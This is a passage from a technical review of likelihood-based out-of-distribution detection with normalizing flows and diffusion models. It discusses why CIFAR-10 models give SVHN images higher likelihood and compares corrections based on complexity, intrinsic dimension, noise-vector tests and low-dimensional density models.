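This also explains why inversion goes only one way. Reaching a high density takes much more probability on a higher-dimensional set than on a lower-dimensional one. Suppose the line now represents the training data and the sheet the OOD data. With ε = 0.0001, the sheet reaches the density of the line only if its weight is 0.9999. The model would then generate OOD points almost all the time, which trained models don't do.

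But one-sidedness does not favour geometry over the other explanations, which can give the same direction. The entropy identity does if SVHN has lower entropy than CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' argument does if there are fewer possible house numbers, and network bias does if house numbers are smoother.

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) provides more specific support. It reports log-likelihoods for 50,000 ImageNet test images of 64 × 64 pixels. These formed two peaks, and the one at higher likelihood came from greyscale photographs. A greyscale image has equal red, green and blue values at each pixel, so these images lie in a flat subspace with 4,096 dimensions instead of 12,288. Because they are part of ImageNet, the model should give them some probability, and geometry predicts high likelihoods for a small part of the data with a lower dimension. However,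 two of the three colour values at each pixel can be predicted exactly from the third, so the result is also consistent with explanations based on network bias and entropy.

A difference in dimension may not be large enough to explain the result for SVHN. If the OOD set has k fewer dimensions, the ratio of the peaks is roughly δ(σ/ε)ᵏ. Dequantization keeps ε at about one grey level or more, so σ/ε is at most about 256, and each missing dimension adds at most 8 bits. Pope and colleagues' estimates for CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by seven dimensions, which would add at most 56 bits. The measured gap under Glow is about 3,300 bits, which would require a difference of more than 400 dimensions.

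The relevant dimension is that of the set the model has learned. Estimates of dimension from diffusion models differ greatly from the usual ones, so the true difference could be larger than seven. But the example assumes that the sheet and the line are equally thin. If images of house numbers vary about half as much as CIFAR-10 photographs in each of 3,072 directions, that produces the whole likelihood gap even when the dimensions are equal.

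### Do the supports overlap?

The explanations make different assumptions about whether the CIFAR-10 distribution could ever produce a house number.

| Explanation | Supports of the two datasets | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sets | Overlap | The score |
| Entropy | Overlap | The score, perhaps also the model |
| Network bias | No assumption | The model |
| Estimation error | Separate | The model |
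| Local dimension | Separate | The model on a set of tiny volume, and a score that ignores volume |

Zhang and Wischik quote Nalisnick and colleagues' description of SVHN as sitting inside CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Means and variances cannot show whether SVHN lies on the support of CIFAR-10. If data are spread uniformly around the unit circle, points clustered at its centre have the same mean and a smaller variance, but they are off the support.

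A detector can be almost perfect even when the supports of the two distributions overlap. For example, two 3,072-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 both have the whole space as their support. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is about 3,072 ± 78 for the first and 768 ± 20 for the second, so a threshold between them makes practically no errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap is implausible because no detector could then be perfect. They are right that overlap rules out a perfect detector, but excellent results on SVHN do not show that the supports are separate.

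Zhang and colleagues assume separate supports, but concede that this assumption is untestable. It does fit how CIFAR-10 is defined, since a distribution of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles seems unlikely to produce a close-up of a house number. But a finite sample cannot distinguish a probability of zero from one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and even a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could mean a high density if the volume is small enough.

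### Is the model wrong, or the score?

A model's density is, by definition, the exact density of its own samples. Yet flows and diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 assign even these samples lower likelihood than images of house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* takes this as evidence against poor fit as the cause. The result shows that thresholding an exact density can fail on realistic images, but the models may still overestimate the density of CIFAR-10 on house numbers.

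The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is narrower than it sounds. Both papers assume separate supports, conclude that the model assigns too much density to house numbers, and attribute its good samples to the tiny volume involved. They differ on whether to call this estimation error or a good model that fails on a small set.

The low scores of generated samples also show that the model fits ordinary images poorly. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* draws on Schirrmeister and colleagues' work to suggest a cause. Glow turns an image into noise variables in several stages, and the early stages handle fine detail. For real images, smooth areas make many of the variables from the early stages cluster tightly around zero, where the noise density is highest. For generated images, the same variables have a standard deviation of 1 because the model draws them from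 a standard Gaussian. If this explanation is right, real CIFAR-10 images are not typical samples of the model either, and images of house numbers are a more extreme case.

### Why does the high density fall on house numbers?

Geometry allows a density spike on any low-dimensional set, including the line formed by copies of one random-pixel image at different brightness levels, but nothing suggests that models give those copies high density. Geometry alone therefore doesn't explain why the spike falls on house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* takes the missing reason from Kirichenko and colleagues and from Schirrmeister and colleagues, which is that flows assign high density to local patterns that house numbers share with photographs.

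The paper finds no conclusive explanation for the bias of diffusion models. It cites a 2023 suggestion by Goodier and Campbell that the network prioritizes fine detail at some noise levels, but notes that this does not explain the low likelihoods of generated samples.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Applying the same fixed shuffle of pixels to every image in both datasets before training would test whether the network's bias causes the inversion. The shuffle leaves the entropies, dimensions, supports and true densities unchanged but moves neighbouring pixels far apart. If a convolutional model still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, local prediction could not be the main cause. If the inversion disappeared, the network would be a necessary part of the explanation, provided that the model still fitted the shuffled images reasonably well.

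A second experiment would use a trained model as the true distribution, so that its density is known everywhere. Zhang and colleagues did this with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from the first and tested both on CelebA. The second fitted the samples worse than the first but detected faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. Repeating the test with SVHN would be more informative. The first Glow gives house numbers high density but never generates them, so its samples contain no direct evidence of that density. If a second model with a different architecture also gave them high density, the cause would have to be either features the samples share with house numbers or a bias common to both networks. Testing several architectures could help distinguish these explanations.

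An experiment with colour could separate the effects of dimension and entropy from that of predictability. Researchers could train a model on colour photographs only, then test it on greyscale copies and on copies with scrambled colours. The scrambled copies would keep the red values and use two fixed tables to assign an arbitrary but unique green and blue value to each red value. In both sets, the red values determine the other two, so the images have the same entropy and the same number of free values. The greyscale copies would look natural, while the scrambled ones would jump between unrelated colours wherever the red value changed slightly. Both sets should score high if low entropy or low dimension is enough to raise the likelihood, but only the greyscale copies should score high if the network assigns higher likelihoods to smoother images.

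## Can a density score be corrected for the complexity or dimension of the input?

A developer can keep a trained density model and change only the score. Several such corrections give fairly good detection on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a well-known failure case for the plain likelihood, but some also worsen results on dataset pairs that the plain likelihood separates almost perfectly. Adding a second threshold on local intrinsic dimension (LID) seems to avoid this problem, although part of its advantage comes from how its AUROC is calculated. Most corrections remain weak when the OOD inputs are also photographs.

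### Corrections for complexity

Two well-known corrections add a second quantity m(x) to the log-likelihood, in the notation of *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*:

score(x) = log p(x) + λ · m(x)

The complexity correction that Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2020 sets λ to 1 and m(x) to the number of bits in the image file after lossless compression. Simple images compress well, so the correction adds less to their scores. Suppose a flow assigns a log-likelihood of −3.5 bits per coordinate to a photograph and −2.4 to an image of a house number, and their compressed files take up 6 and 4.5 bits per coordinate. The corrected scores are 2.5 for the photograph and 2.1 for the house number, so the photograph now ranks as more normal.

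A compressor that encodes an image in b bits in effect assigns it a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ, because only a limited number of images can have short codes. The correction therefore compares the trained model with a second, very general model of images.

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues (2019) makes this comparison explicit. They train a background model with the same architecture on distorted copies of the training images and set m(x) = −log p_background(x). The distortion should destroy the images' content but keep their general statistics, which then cancel in the ratio. The method works only to the extent that the background model resembles the unknown OOD distribution, and it also requires a choice of λ.

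Both corrections penalise simple images even when simple images are normal. If the training data are house numbers (SVHN), the complexity correction raises the scores of CIFAR-10 photographs more than those of house numbers. In tests from *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, this lowered the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.771, and the likelihood ratio lowered it to 0.302. Among the values of λ the paper tested, those that fixed inverted pairs worsened detection when the two datasets swapped roles.

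### Typicality and density of states

Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is far from the training average in either direction. It needs no second model, but it works poorly if the training images vary widely in likelihood. In *The Signal in the Noise*, the test most strongly flagged CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which had higher likelihoods than any image of a house number.

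Density of states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues introduced in 2021, checks several statistics at once. For a flow f from data to noise, these are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the noise vector f(x), and the volume term log |det J(x)|. The method fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate kⱼ to the training values of each statistic Tⱼ, then adds the results:

score(x) = log k₁(T₁(x)) + log k₂(T₂(x)) + log k₃(T₃(x))

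The log-likelihood is the sum of the other two statistics, but looking at them separately can reveal differences that cancel in the sum. Suppose normal images have a noise term near −4,000 and a volume term near 1,000. An image with terms of −5,000 and 2,000 has the usual log-likelihood of −3,000, so the typicality test accepts it even though both terms are very unusual.

*The Signal in the Noise* compared these methods on one continuous flow per training dataset. The table gives the AUROC.

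| Training data and OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| SVHN and CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 |

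Typicality and density of states do little harm where the likelihood already works, but both are worse than chance at separating faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. The complexity correction fails badly on the model trained on faces and worsens the inversion against SVHN. The paper calls these failures severe but doesn't identify their cause. It estimated complexity using only PNG compression, whereas the original method takes the smallest file from several compressors.

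Choi and colleagues' ensemble correction, which separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly with Glow, has not worked with newer models either. *The Signal in the Noise* reports an AUROC of 0.332 on this pair with an ensemble of five continuous flows. The flows disagreed about as much on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN, so subtracting the variance of their likelihoods helped little.

### Why dimension could help

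The probability a model puts near an input depends on both the density and the local intrinsic dimension (LID) there. If a model spreads its probability in a layer of thickness ε around low-dimensional sets, two points with equal density have about the same probability within a distance ε. Extending the radius from ε to R multiplies this probability by roughly (R/ε)^LID. If R is ten times ε, the factor is 10 on a line and 100 on a sheet. Of two inputs with equally high density, the one with the higher LID therefore has more probability near it.

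Leung and colleagues prove an exact version for points on the support of a distribution. As a ball around such a point shrinks, the slope of the log of the ball's probability against the log of its radius tends to the local intrinsic dimension (LID) at that point.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* uses this connection and its example of a common sheet and a rare line to justify a test on LID. Nearest-neighbour estimators are unsuitable for the test because an OOD input may have no training points nearby, so the paper estimates LID from the trained model instead.

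### Reading dimension off a trained model

Run forwards, a flow turns noise into data. The Jacobian of this forward map has D singular values, which measure how far the flow stretches each of D perpendicular directions of the noise. Directions in which the data hardly vary have singular values close to zero, so the estimate is

LID(x) = number of singular values greater than τ

For example, a flow that turns standard Gaussian noise into a strip with standard deviations of 1 and 0.001 has singular values of 1 and 0.001. With a cut-off of τ = 0.01, the estimated dimension is 1, and with τ = 0.0001 it is 2. All the singular values of an invertible flow are positive, so without a cut-off the estimate would always be the ambient dimension.

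For diffusion models, the paper adapts a method that Stanczuk and colleagues published in 2022. It uses the score vectors of the diffusion model, the gradients of the noisy data's log-density:

1. Add a small amount of noise to the input more than D times, each time starting from the original.
2. Compute the score vector at each noisy copy. Close to the support, these vectors point almost straight back to it, so they are perpendicular to the directions in which the data can vary.
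3. Put the vectors side by side in a matrix and count its singular values above τ. This count estimates the number of perpendicular directions.
4. Subtract the count from D to get the LID.

For instance, the score vectors near the point (1, 0) on the unit circle are all nearly horizontal, so the matrix has one large singular value and the estimated dimension is 2 − 1 = 1.

No single value of τ worked for all datasets. The paper therefore calibrates τ with local principal component analysis (PCA), which counts the directions in which a training point's neighbours vary appreciably. A search adjusts τ until the model's average LID on 80 training images matches the average from local PCA. The calibration requires no OOD data. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it raised the flow's AUROC to 0.936, from about 0.73 with either of two fixed values of τ. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, it made almost no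 difference.

The paper also checked the estimates on artificial data with 800 coordinates and between 50 and 200 intrinsic dimensions. The estimates stayed at the correct dimension over a range of cut-offs. However, these datasets were flat because they repeated the same values in several coordinates, so the check provides little evidence about curved sets in high dimensions.

### The dual-threshold rule

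The detector accepts an input only if

log p(x) ≥ a and LID(x) ≥ b

and flags everything else. Compared with a plain density detector that has the same likelihood threshold, it additionally flags inputs with high likelihood and low LID. The table gives its results for flows, with AUROC adapted to two thresholds.

| Training data and OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Dual threshold |
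|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.639 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |

With diffusion models, the rule reached 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.912 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.648 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

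The paper takes these results as strong support for its geometric explanation of likelihood inversion, but its ablation suggests a simpler reading. On the two inverted pairs, LID alone matches the dual rule's AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.951. When the two datasets in each pair swap roles, LID alone gets 0.014 and 0.006. Each pair's two AUROCs add up to about 0.95, and they would add up to 1 for a score that ignores the training data. These LID estimates therefore behave much like a fixed measure of image complexity. The improvement shows that filtering out simple images helps when the training images are complex, which the other explanations of inversion also predict.

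### The area under a two-threshold frontier

With a single score, each false-alarm rate corresponds to one threshold and one detection rate. The AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. With two thresholds, many combinations of a and b give the same false-alarm rate but different detection rates. The paper computes both rates for up to 500,000 combinations, keeps the best detection rate at each false-alarm rate, and reports the area under the resulting curve.

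This area measures how well the rule could do if the developer knew the best combination for the OOD data. Setting b very low turns off the LID test and leaves the plain likelihood. Apart from approximation error, the area therefore can't be lower than the likelihood's AUROC or, by the same reasoning, that of LID alone. So the unchanged 0.987 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 doesn't show that a developer can add the LID test without making detection worse. The complexity correction can score below the likelihood, because each version has a single fixed λ.

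Dividing the allowed false alarms between the two tests can considerably reduce the share of OOD inputs detected. Suppose in-distribution inputs have normally distributed LIDs, OOD inputs have LIDs two standard deviations lower on average, and the likelihood test detects no OOD inputs. If the developer allows 5% false alarms and uses only the LID test, it detects 64% of OOD inputs. If the developer doesn't know which test will be useful and allows 2.5% for each, the LID test detects only 52%.

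### Inputs that the rule misses

The dual rule accepts any OOD input with high likelihood and high LID. This matters most when both datasets contain photographs. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.521 to 0.562, whereas for Fashion-MNIST against a set of handwritten letters and digits, it rose from 0.394 to 0.596.

LID also does not measure how far a set extends. Suppose a model puts equally high density on a long curve of normal inputs and a very short arc of OOD inputs. Both sets have dimension 1, so the rule cannot separate them, even though the arc has much less probability. A smaller extent affects the LID estimate only if it pushes singular values below the cut-off.

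The rule can also reject normal inputs that lie on a lower-dimensional part of the support. In the earlier example of a square and a segment, the 1% of data on the segment have LID 1, so a threshold between 1 and 2 flags all of them. The rule may reject greyscale photographs in a mostly colour dataset for the same reason.

### FLIPD and the theory of LID from diffusion models

The matrix method needs thousands of score vectors for each image. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, introduced a much faster estimator called FLIPD. It uses the rule that, for a small blur of width σ, the log-density at a point on the support changes in proportion to (LID − D)·log σ. Tempczyk and colleagues' LIDL estimates this slope by training several flows on data with different amounts of noise. A single diffusion model already covers all the noise levels, and FLIPD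 obtains the slope from its score function s at one of them:

FLIPD(x) = D + σ² · (trace of the Jacobian of s at x + ‖s(x)‖²)

(Some diffusion models shrink the data as they add noise, and x then needs the same rescaling.)

We can see why this works when the data lie on a flat set. At a perpendicular displacement v from the support, the perpendicular part of the score is −v/σ², so its derivative is −1/σ² in each of the D − d perpendicular directions. If the density within the support is nearly constant, the trace of the score's Jacobian is −(D − d)/σ² and the score on the support is zero, so FLIPD gives D − (D − d) = d.

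The slope theorem of Leung and colleagues also justifies FLIPD for curved supports, provided that separate pieces of the support are a positive distance apart. The theorem assumes a perfectly learned score and a noise level approaching zero, where trained networks become unstable.

For CIFAR-10-sized images, FLIPD took 0.13 seconds per image and the matrix method took 10.8 seconds. For larger images, FLIPD took 0.20 seconds using the compressed representation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, while the matrix method took more than two hours. On an artificial mixture with dimensions 10, 30 and 90 in a 100-dimensional space, FLIPD's average error was 1.3, compared with 8.5 for LIDL. FLIPD also ranked the dimensions correctly on every mixture in Kamkari and colleagues' main comparison, which matters most for detection.

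### Estimators that disagree on images

The true LID of a photograph is unknown, and estimates vary widely. Pope and colleagues' nearest-neighbour estimate for MNIST was 13, while FLIPD with a fully connected network gave about 130. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) quotes score-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

Both families of estimators have known biases. According to *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026), the standard nearest-neighbour estimator for images is biased downwards, and the bias grows with the true dimension. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) examines two reasons why estimates from diffusion models can be too high.

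Their own estimator is the error that a diffusion model makes when it predicts the noise in a noisy input. On an exactly low-dimensional support, a perfect model can recognise noise that pushes the input off the support, but not noise that moves it along the support. With noise scaled to variance 1 in each coordinate, the expected squared error is then about 1 in each direction along the support and 0 in the others, so the total equals the LID. If the data have a small Gaussian thickness h around the support, the expected error is at least

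d + (D − d) · h²/(σ² + h²)

For d = 26 and D = 3,072, a thickness of a tenth of the noise width raises this bound from 26 to 56, and a thickness equal to the noise width raises it to 1,549. Thousands of slightly noisy directions can therefore add more to the bound than the few directions in which the data really vary.

The other reason is that a network may fit the data poorly. On a curved 32-dimensional set in a 128-dimensional space, FLIPD's average error at a noise width of 0.05 was 30.5 with a fully connected network and 3.3 with a transformer. At a width of 0.01, even the transformer's error was 20.2. *FiGuRO* (2026) also reports inflated FLIPD estimates at low noise levels and uses a wider range of noise to try to avoid them.

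The dual rule uses only the order of the estimates, so a constant bias would not affect it, but the order also changes between estimators. For CelebA against SVHN, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.949 with the flow and only 0.747 with the diffusion model. Kamkari and colleagues compared FLIPD and the matrix method on the same image network by their rank correlation with PNG file size. FLIPD's correlation was 0.876 on SVHN and 0.819 on CIFAR-10, while the matrix method's was 0.573 and 0.894, so the two methods cannot rank the images identically. FLIPD's correlations were above 0.8 on all four small-image datasets, so replacing file size with estimated dimension changes the correction less than the different theories suggest.

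### EigenScore

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use a diffusion model's uncertainty about the clean image instead of its likelihood. If g(y) is the model's best guess of the clean image behind a noisy image y, the covariance of the possible clean images is

Cov(x | y) = σ² · Jacobian of g at y

EigenScore uses eigenvalues to measure how uncertain the model is in different directions. It adds the few largest eigenvalues at each of several noise levels, standardises each sum using the training images, and flags inputs with a high total.

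The sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by σ², equals D plus σ² times the trace in the FLIPD formula, so at low noise this quantity approximates the LID on the support. The dual rule flags inputs with a low LID, whereas EigenScore flags inputs with large eigenvalues, so one method could flag a simple image that the other classifies as normal. But the two are not exact opposites, because EigenScore uses moderate noise and only the largest eigenvalues.

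Shoushtari and colleagues argue that uncertainty must rise on OOD inputs because a denoiser trained on the wrong data makes larger errors than one trained on the right data. They compare two denoisers on the same images, but a detector has to compare one denoiser's errors on two sets of images. House numbers may be easier to denoise than photographs, even for a model trained on photographs.

EigenScore can fail completely when the training data are Gaussian, because the covariance of the clean input given a noisy input is then the same for every noisy input. For example, if the data are Gaussian along a line in a plane, a perfect model would give a point far off the line the same EigenScore as a training point.

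Image distributions are not Gaussian, but EigenScore does well on some difficult pairs of image datasets. With CIFAR-10 as training data, its AUROC was 0.884 against CIFAR-100, where the next best method in the comparison had 0.618. It had 0.885 against CelebA and 0.825 against SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as training data, its AUROC was much lower, at 0.652 against CIFAR-10, 0.700 against CelebA and 0.683 against SVHN.

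Shoushtari and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of noise levels and how to combine repeated measurements. In their ablation with five noise levels and averaging throughout, the result for CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448. With ten levels it was 0.589, but the result for CIFAR-100 against SVHN dropped from 0.648 to 0.521. The best settings therefore depend on the OOD data.

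Results against CelebA also depend on how researchers resize the images. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a 2024 study by Heng and colleagues in which a detector's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the faces. Enlarging images blurs them, and the detector can pick up the blur. Figures from papers with different preprocessing are therefore not directly comparable.

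### Several statistics along the diffusion path

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue against reducing an input to one number. They prove that for almost any single statistic, some OOD distributions produce exactly the same distribution of values as the training data, so a test on that statistic does no better than chance at detecting them.

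DISC adds noise to an image at several levels, denoises it each time, and compares the noisy and denoised versions. The comparisons cover pixel error, perceptual similarity, local structure, texture and frequency content, and the stability of the network's internal features. The resulting numbers form a point, which an isolation forest scores by how few random splits separate it from other points. Training the forest requires only normal images.

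The extra statistics gave mixed results on ordinary OOD detection. With CIFAR-10 as training data, DISC's average AUROC was 0.826, slightly below the 0.842 of the Mahalanobis distance on classifier features. With ImageNet, it was 0.740, against 0.653 for the best classifier-based detector. On a selection of tables from ADBench, DISC averaged 0.86, while plain reconstruction error, the tabular counterpart of pixel error, scored 0.84 with the same kind of forest.

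The clearer benefit was in identifying the kind of OOD input. With ImageNet as the training data, a small classifier given labelled examples of each kind reached 62% accuracy using DISC's statistics and 34% using the combined scores of the classifier-based detectors. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%. DISC also takes longer than a detector that runs the network once. Using more statistics can reveal more differences between distributions, but it can't distinguish distributions that agree on all of those statistics.

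### Testing the noise vector

A flow that fits its training distribution perfectly turns inputs from that distribution into Gaussian noise, so the D coordinates of each noise vector should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Signal in the Noise* tests two consequences of this with a method called SITN.

The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the values of the coordinates with a normal distribution. If z₍₁₎, …, z₍D₎ are the coordinates in increasing order and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, it equals

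AD = −D − sum over i of ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

The second statistic detects patterns in the order of the coordinates. The vector's power spectrum gives the strength of each frequency, and the statistic is the spectrum's standard deviation divided by its mean. For independent Gaussian noise the theoretical value is 1, and repeating patterns raise it.

Both tests can detect unusual inputs that the noise density does not flag. If half the coordinates are 1 and half are −1, in random order, the vector's squared length is D, as for typical noise. Its density therefore looks ordinary, but its Anderson–Darling statistic is very large. If the coordinates are instead normal draws sorted from lowest to highest, the Anderson–Darling statistic is ordinary, but the power spectrum reveals the pattern.

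SITN converts each statistic to its percentile among held-out normal images and takes the higher percentile as the OOD score. Because this fixed rule combines the tests into a single score, its AUROC has the usual meaning, unlike the area for the dual rule. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC was 0.946 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA. With CelebA as the normal data, it was 0.986 against SVHN and 0.910 against CIFAR-10. SITN also reached 0.986 with SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the reverse of the standard pair, so it avoided the damage that the complexity correction causes.

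The paper also tested 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and compression artefacts. SITN's average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. SITN was weakest on reduced contrast, at 0.60, where typicality and density of states both did better.

A second set of held-out normal images is used to set the false-alarm rate of the combined score. The measured rates were close to the intended ones, but the proven guarantee is loose. With 5,000 calibration images, an intended rate of 5% and 95% confidence, it allows a rate of almost 20%. A poor flow mainly makes SITN miss more OOD inputs rather than raise more false alarms, because the calibration accounts for how the flow behaves on normal images.

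Degenerate data undermine the assumption behind the tests, because even the best flow can only approximate their distribution. In the experiments, large patches of constant background kept their structure in the noise vector, and the Anderson–Darling statistic flagged them even in CIFAR-10 photographs. *The Signal in the Noise* gives the network's architecture as a likely cause. Near-degeneracy could also contribute, since the pixels in a constant patch are nearly identical.

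## Does it help to estimate density on the learned low-dimensional set?

Estimating density on a learned low-dimensional set prevents the unbounded likelihoods that degenerate data cause, but it does not reliably improve detection. These models separate Fashion-MNIST from MNIST well. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the ranking was badly inverted, they mostly just make it nearly random. They can also give an excellent score to an input far from the set. Density in the features of a pretrained classifier works much better against SVHN, mainly because of the features.

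### Two steps instead of one

To avoid manifold overfitting, in which a model learns the support but not the distribution on it, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues split the training into two steps:

1. Train an encoder g, which compresses each input x to a code of d numbers, and a decoder G, which restores the input from its code.
2. Keep both networks fixed and fit a density p_Z to the codes of the training data by maximum likelihood.

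If the data lie on a curve, each code needs only one number, and the codes fill an interval of positive length, so the likelihood in step 2 can't grow without limit. Step 1 can also use models other than an ordinary autoencoder, such as a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A generative adversarial network has no usable likelihood, but adding an encoder and a density for the codes gives it one.

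A density for the codes is not yet a density for the data, because the decoder may stretch some regions more than others. The injective change-of-variables formula corrects for this:

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) − ½ log det(JᵀJ)

Here J is the D × d matrix of partial derivatives of the decoder at g(x). The square root of det(JᵀJ) measures how much the decoder stretches d-dimensional volume. J has no determinant because it isn't square. For example, the decoder G(z) = (cos 2z, sin 2z) wraps a line around the unit circle. JᵀJ is 4 everywhere, so the correction is −log 2. Each piece of the line becomes an arc twice as long, which halves the probability per unit of length.

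### When the method recovers the true distribution

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that the approach is correct if encoding and then decoding a data point returns the same point, G(g(x)) = x, with probability one over the data. A model that matches the distribution of the codes then also matches the distribution of the data after decoding. If the data also have a continuous, positive density within the support and both networks have continuous derivatives, the codes have an ordinary density, which maximum likelihood can find given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

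The unit circle does not meet these conditions. Any continuous function that assigns one number to each point of the circle gives some pair of opposite points the same number, so the decoder can't restore both. In theory, the encoder can cut the circle at one point and use the angle as the code, but it then has to jump from 0 to 2π at the cut, which a neural network can only approximate with a very steep slope.

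Sets other than circles have this problem too. Ross, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Implicit Manifold Learning for Topology-Aware Density Estimation* that a smooth d-dimensional set may need up to 2d coordinates to avoid such collisions. Using more than d coordinates doesn't solve the problem, because the codes then lie on a d-dimensional subset of the code space and their distribution is degenerate.

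The developer also has to guess d. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used 20 for all their image datasets, close to Pope and colleagues' estimates, and did not tune it. Manifold overfitting can return in step 2 if d is too large, and the encoder has to discard information if d is too small. In one simulation with Gaussian data that filled a plane, a variational autoencoder with one-number codes still approximated the data, but a two-step model with one-number codes failed completely.

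### Rectangular flows

*Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* (Caterini, Pleiss and colleagues, 2021) builds the encoder and decoder from normalizing flows. To generate a 28 × 28 image from 20 noise values, a small flow transforms the 20 values, the model appends 764 zeros, and a large flow turns the 784 values into an image. To encode an image, the model runs the large flow backwards, drops the last 764 values and runs the small flow backwards. For an image on the learned set, the dropped values are all zero, so dropping them loses no information. The flows are called rectangular because the Jacobian of the map from noise to image has 784 rows and 20 columns.

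An earlier method, which Brehmer and Cranmer published in 2020, trains the large flow to minimise reconstruction error and the small one to maximise the likelihood of its inputs. It ignores the volume term during training. Caterini and colleagues train both flows together on

log p(x) − β · (reconstruction error)²

with the volume term included in log p(x). The penalty is necessary because the formula evaluates the density at the input's projection onto the learned set. Without it, the model could score well with a set that passes nowhere near the data.

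In an experiment on a circle, separate training recovered the circle but usually not the distribution on it. The large flow moved fastest along the circle where the data were densest, which squeezed most of the codes into a small region that the small flow fitted badly. Joint training usually recovered both the circle and the distribution.

### Defining the set by an equation

Ross and colleagues define the set without using codes. They train a network F with D − d outputs and take the set to be all points where every output is zero. For the unit circle, F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 works, and its zeros form the whole circle without a cut. F must be zero on the data and nonzero elsewhere, and its matrix of derivatives must have full rank on the set. The square of x₁² + x₂² − 1 has the same zeros but violates the rank condition, because its derivatives are also zero on the circle.

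Training lowers the size of F on the data and raises it at other points where F is close to zero. Another term in the loss keeps the derivatives of F from vanishing. Without these safeguards, F can become zero almost everywhere. Once F is trained, an energy-based model learns the density on the set.

Ross and colleagues compared this model with a two-step energy-based model on data whose shape they knew, including flood locations on a globe. Their model fit the floods better, with a distance of 0.014 between the learned and true distributions, compared with 0.056 for the two-step model. But on images it was slower to train than a related autoencoder, taking about 3 seconds for one step of training the density, compared with 0.5 seconds.

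The density is zero everywhere off the learned set. No network learns the set exactly, so even normal test inputs fall slightly off it and get zero density, as Ross and colleagues note. To use the model as a detector, a developer would have to move each input onto the set first or score its distance from the set separately.

### A blind spot far from the data

Suppose the data lie on the unit circle, with a density proportional to exp(cos θ) at angle θ, so they are densest at (1, 0). The encoder returns a point's angle, and the decoder returns the point on the circle at that angle.

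| Input | Density at its projection | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.34 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.046 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.34 | 1 |

No training point can fall at (2, 0), but a detector that uses only the density gives it the best possible score because its projection is (1, 0). The detector gives the worst score to (−1, 0), which is rare but normal, and so flags it before (2, 0). A Gaussian detector with a pseudo-inverse similarly ignores deviations in zero-variance directions.

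A trained encoder may behave differently from this one. Training constrains it only on the data, so it might map (2, 0) to a code far from all training codes, where p_Z is low. The theorem does not cover such inputs, and whether the density identifies them as out-of-distribution depends on how the encoder happens to map points outside the data.

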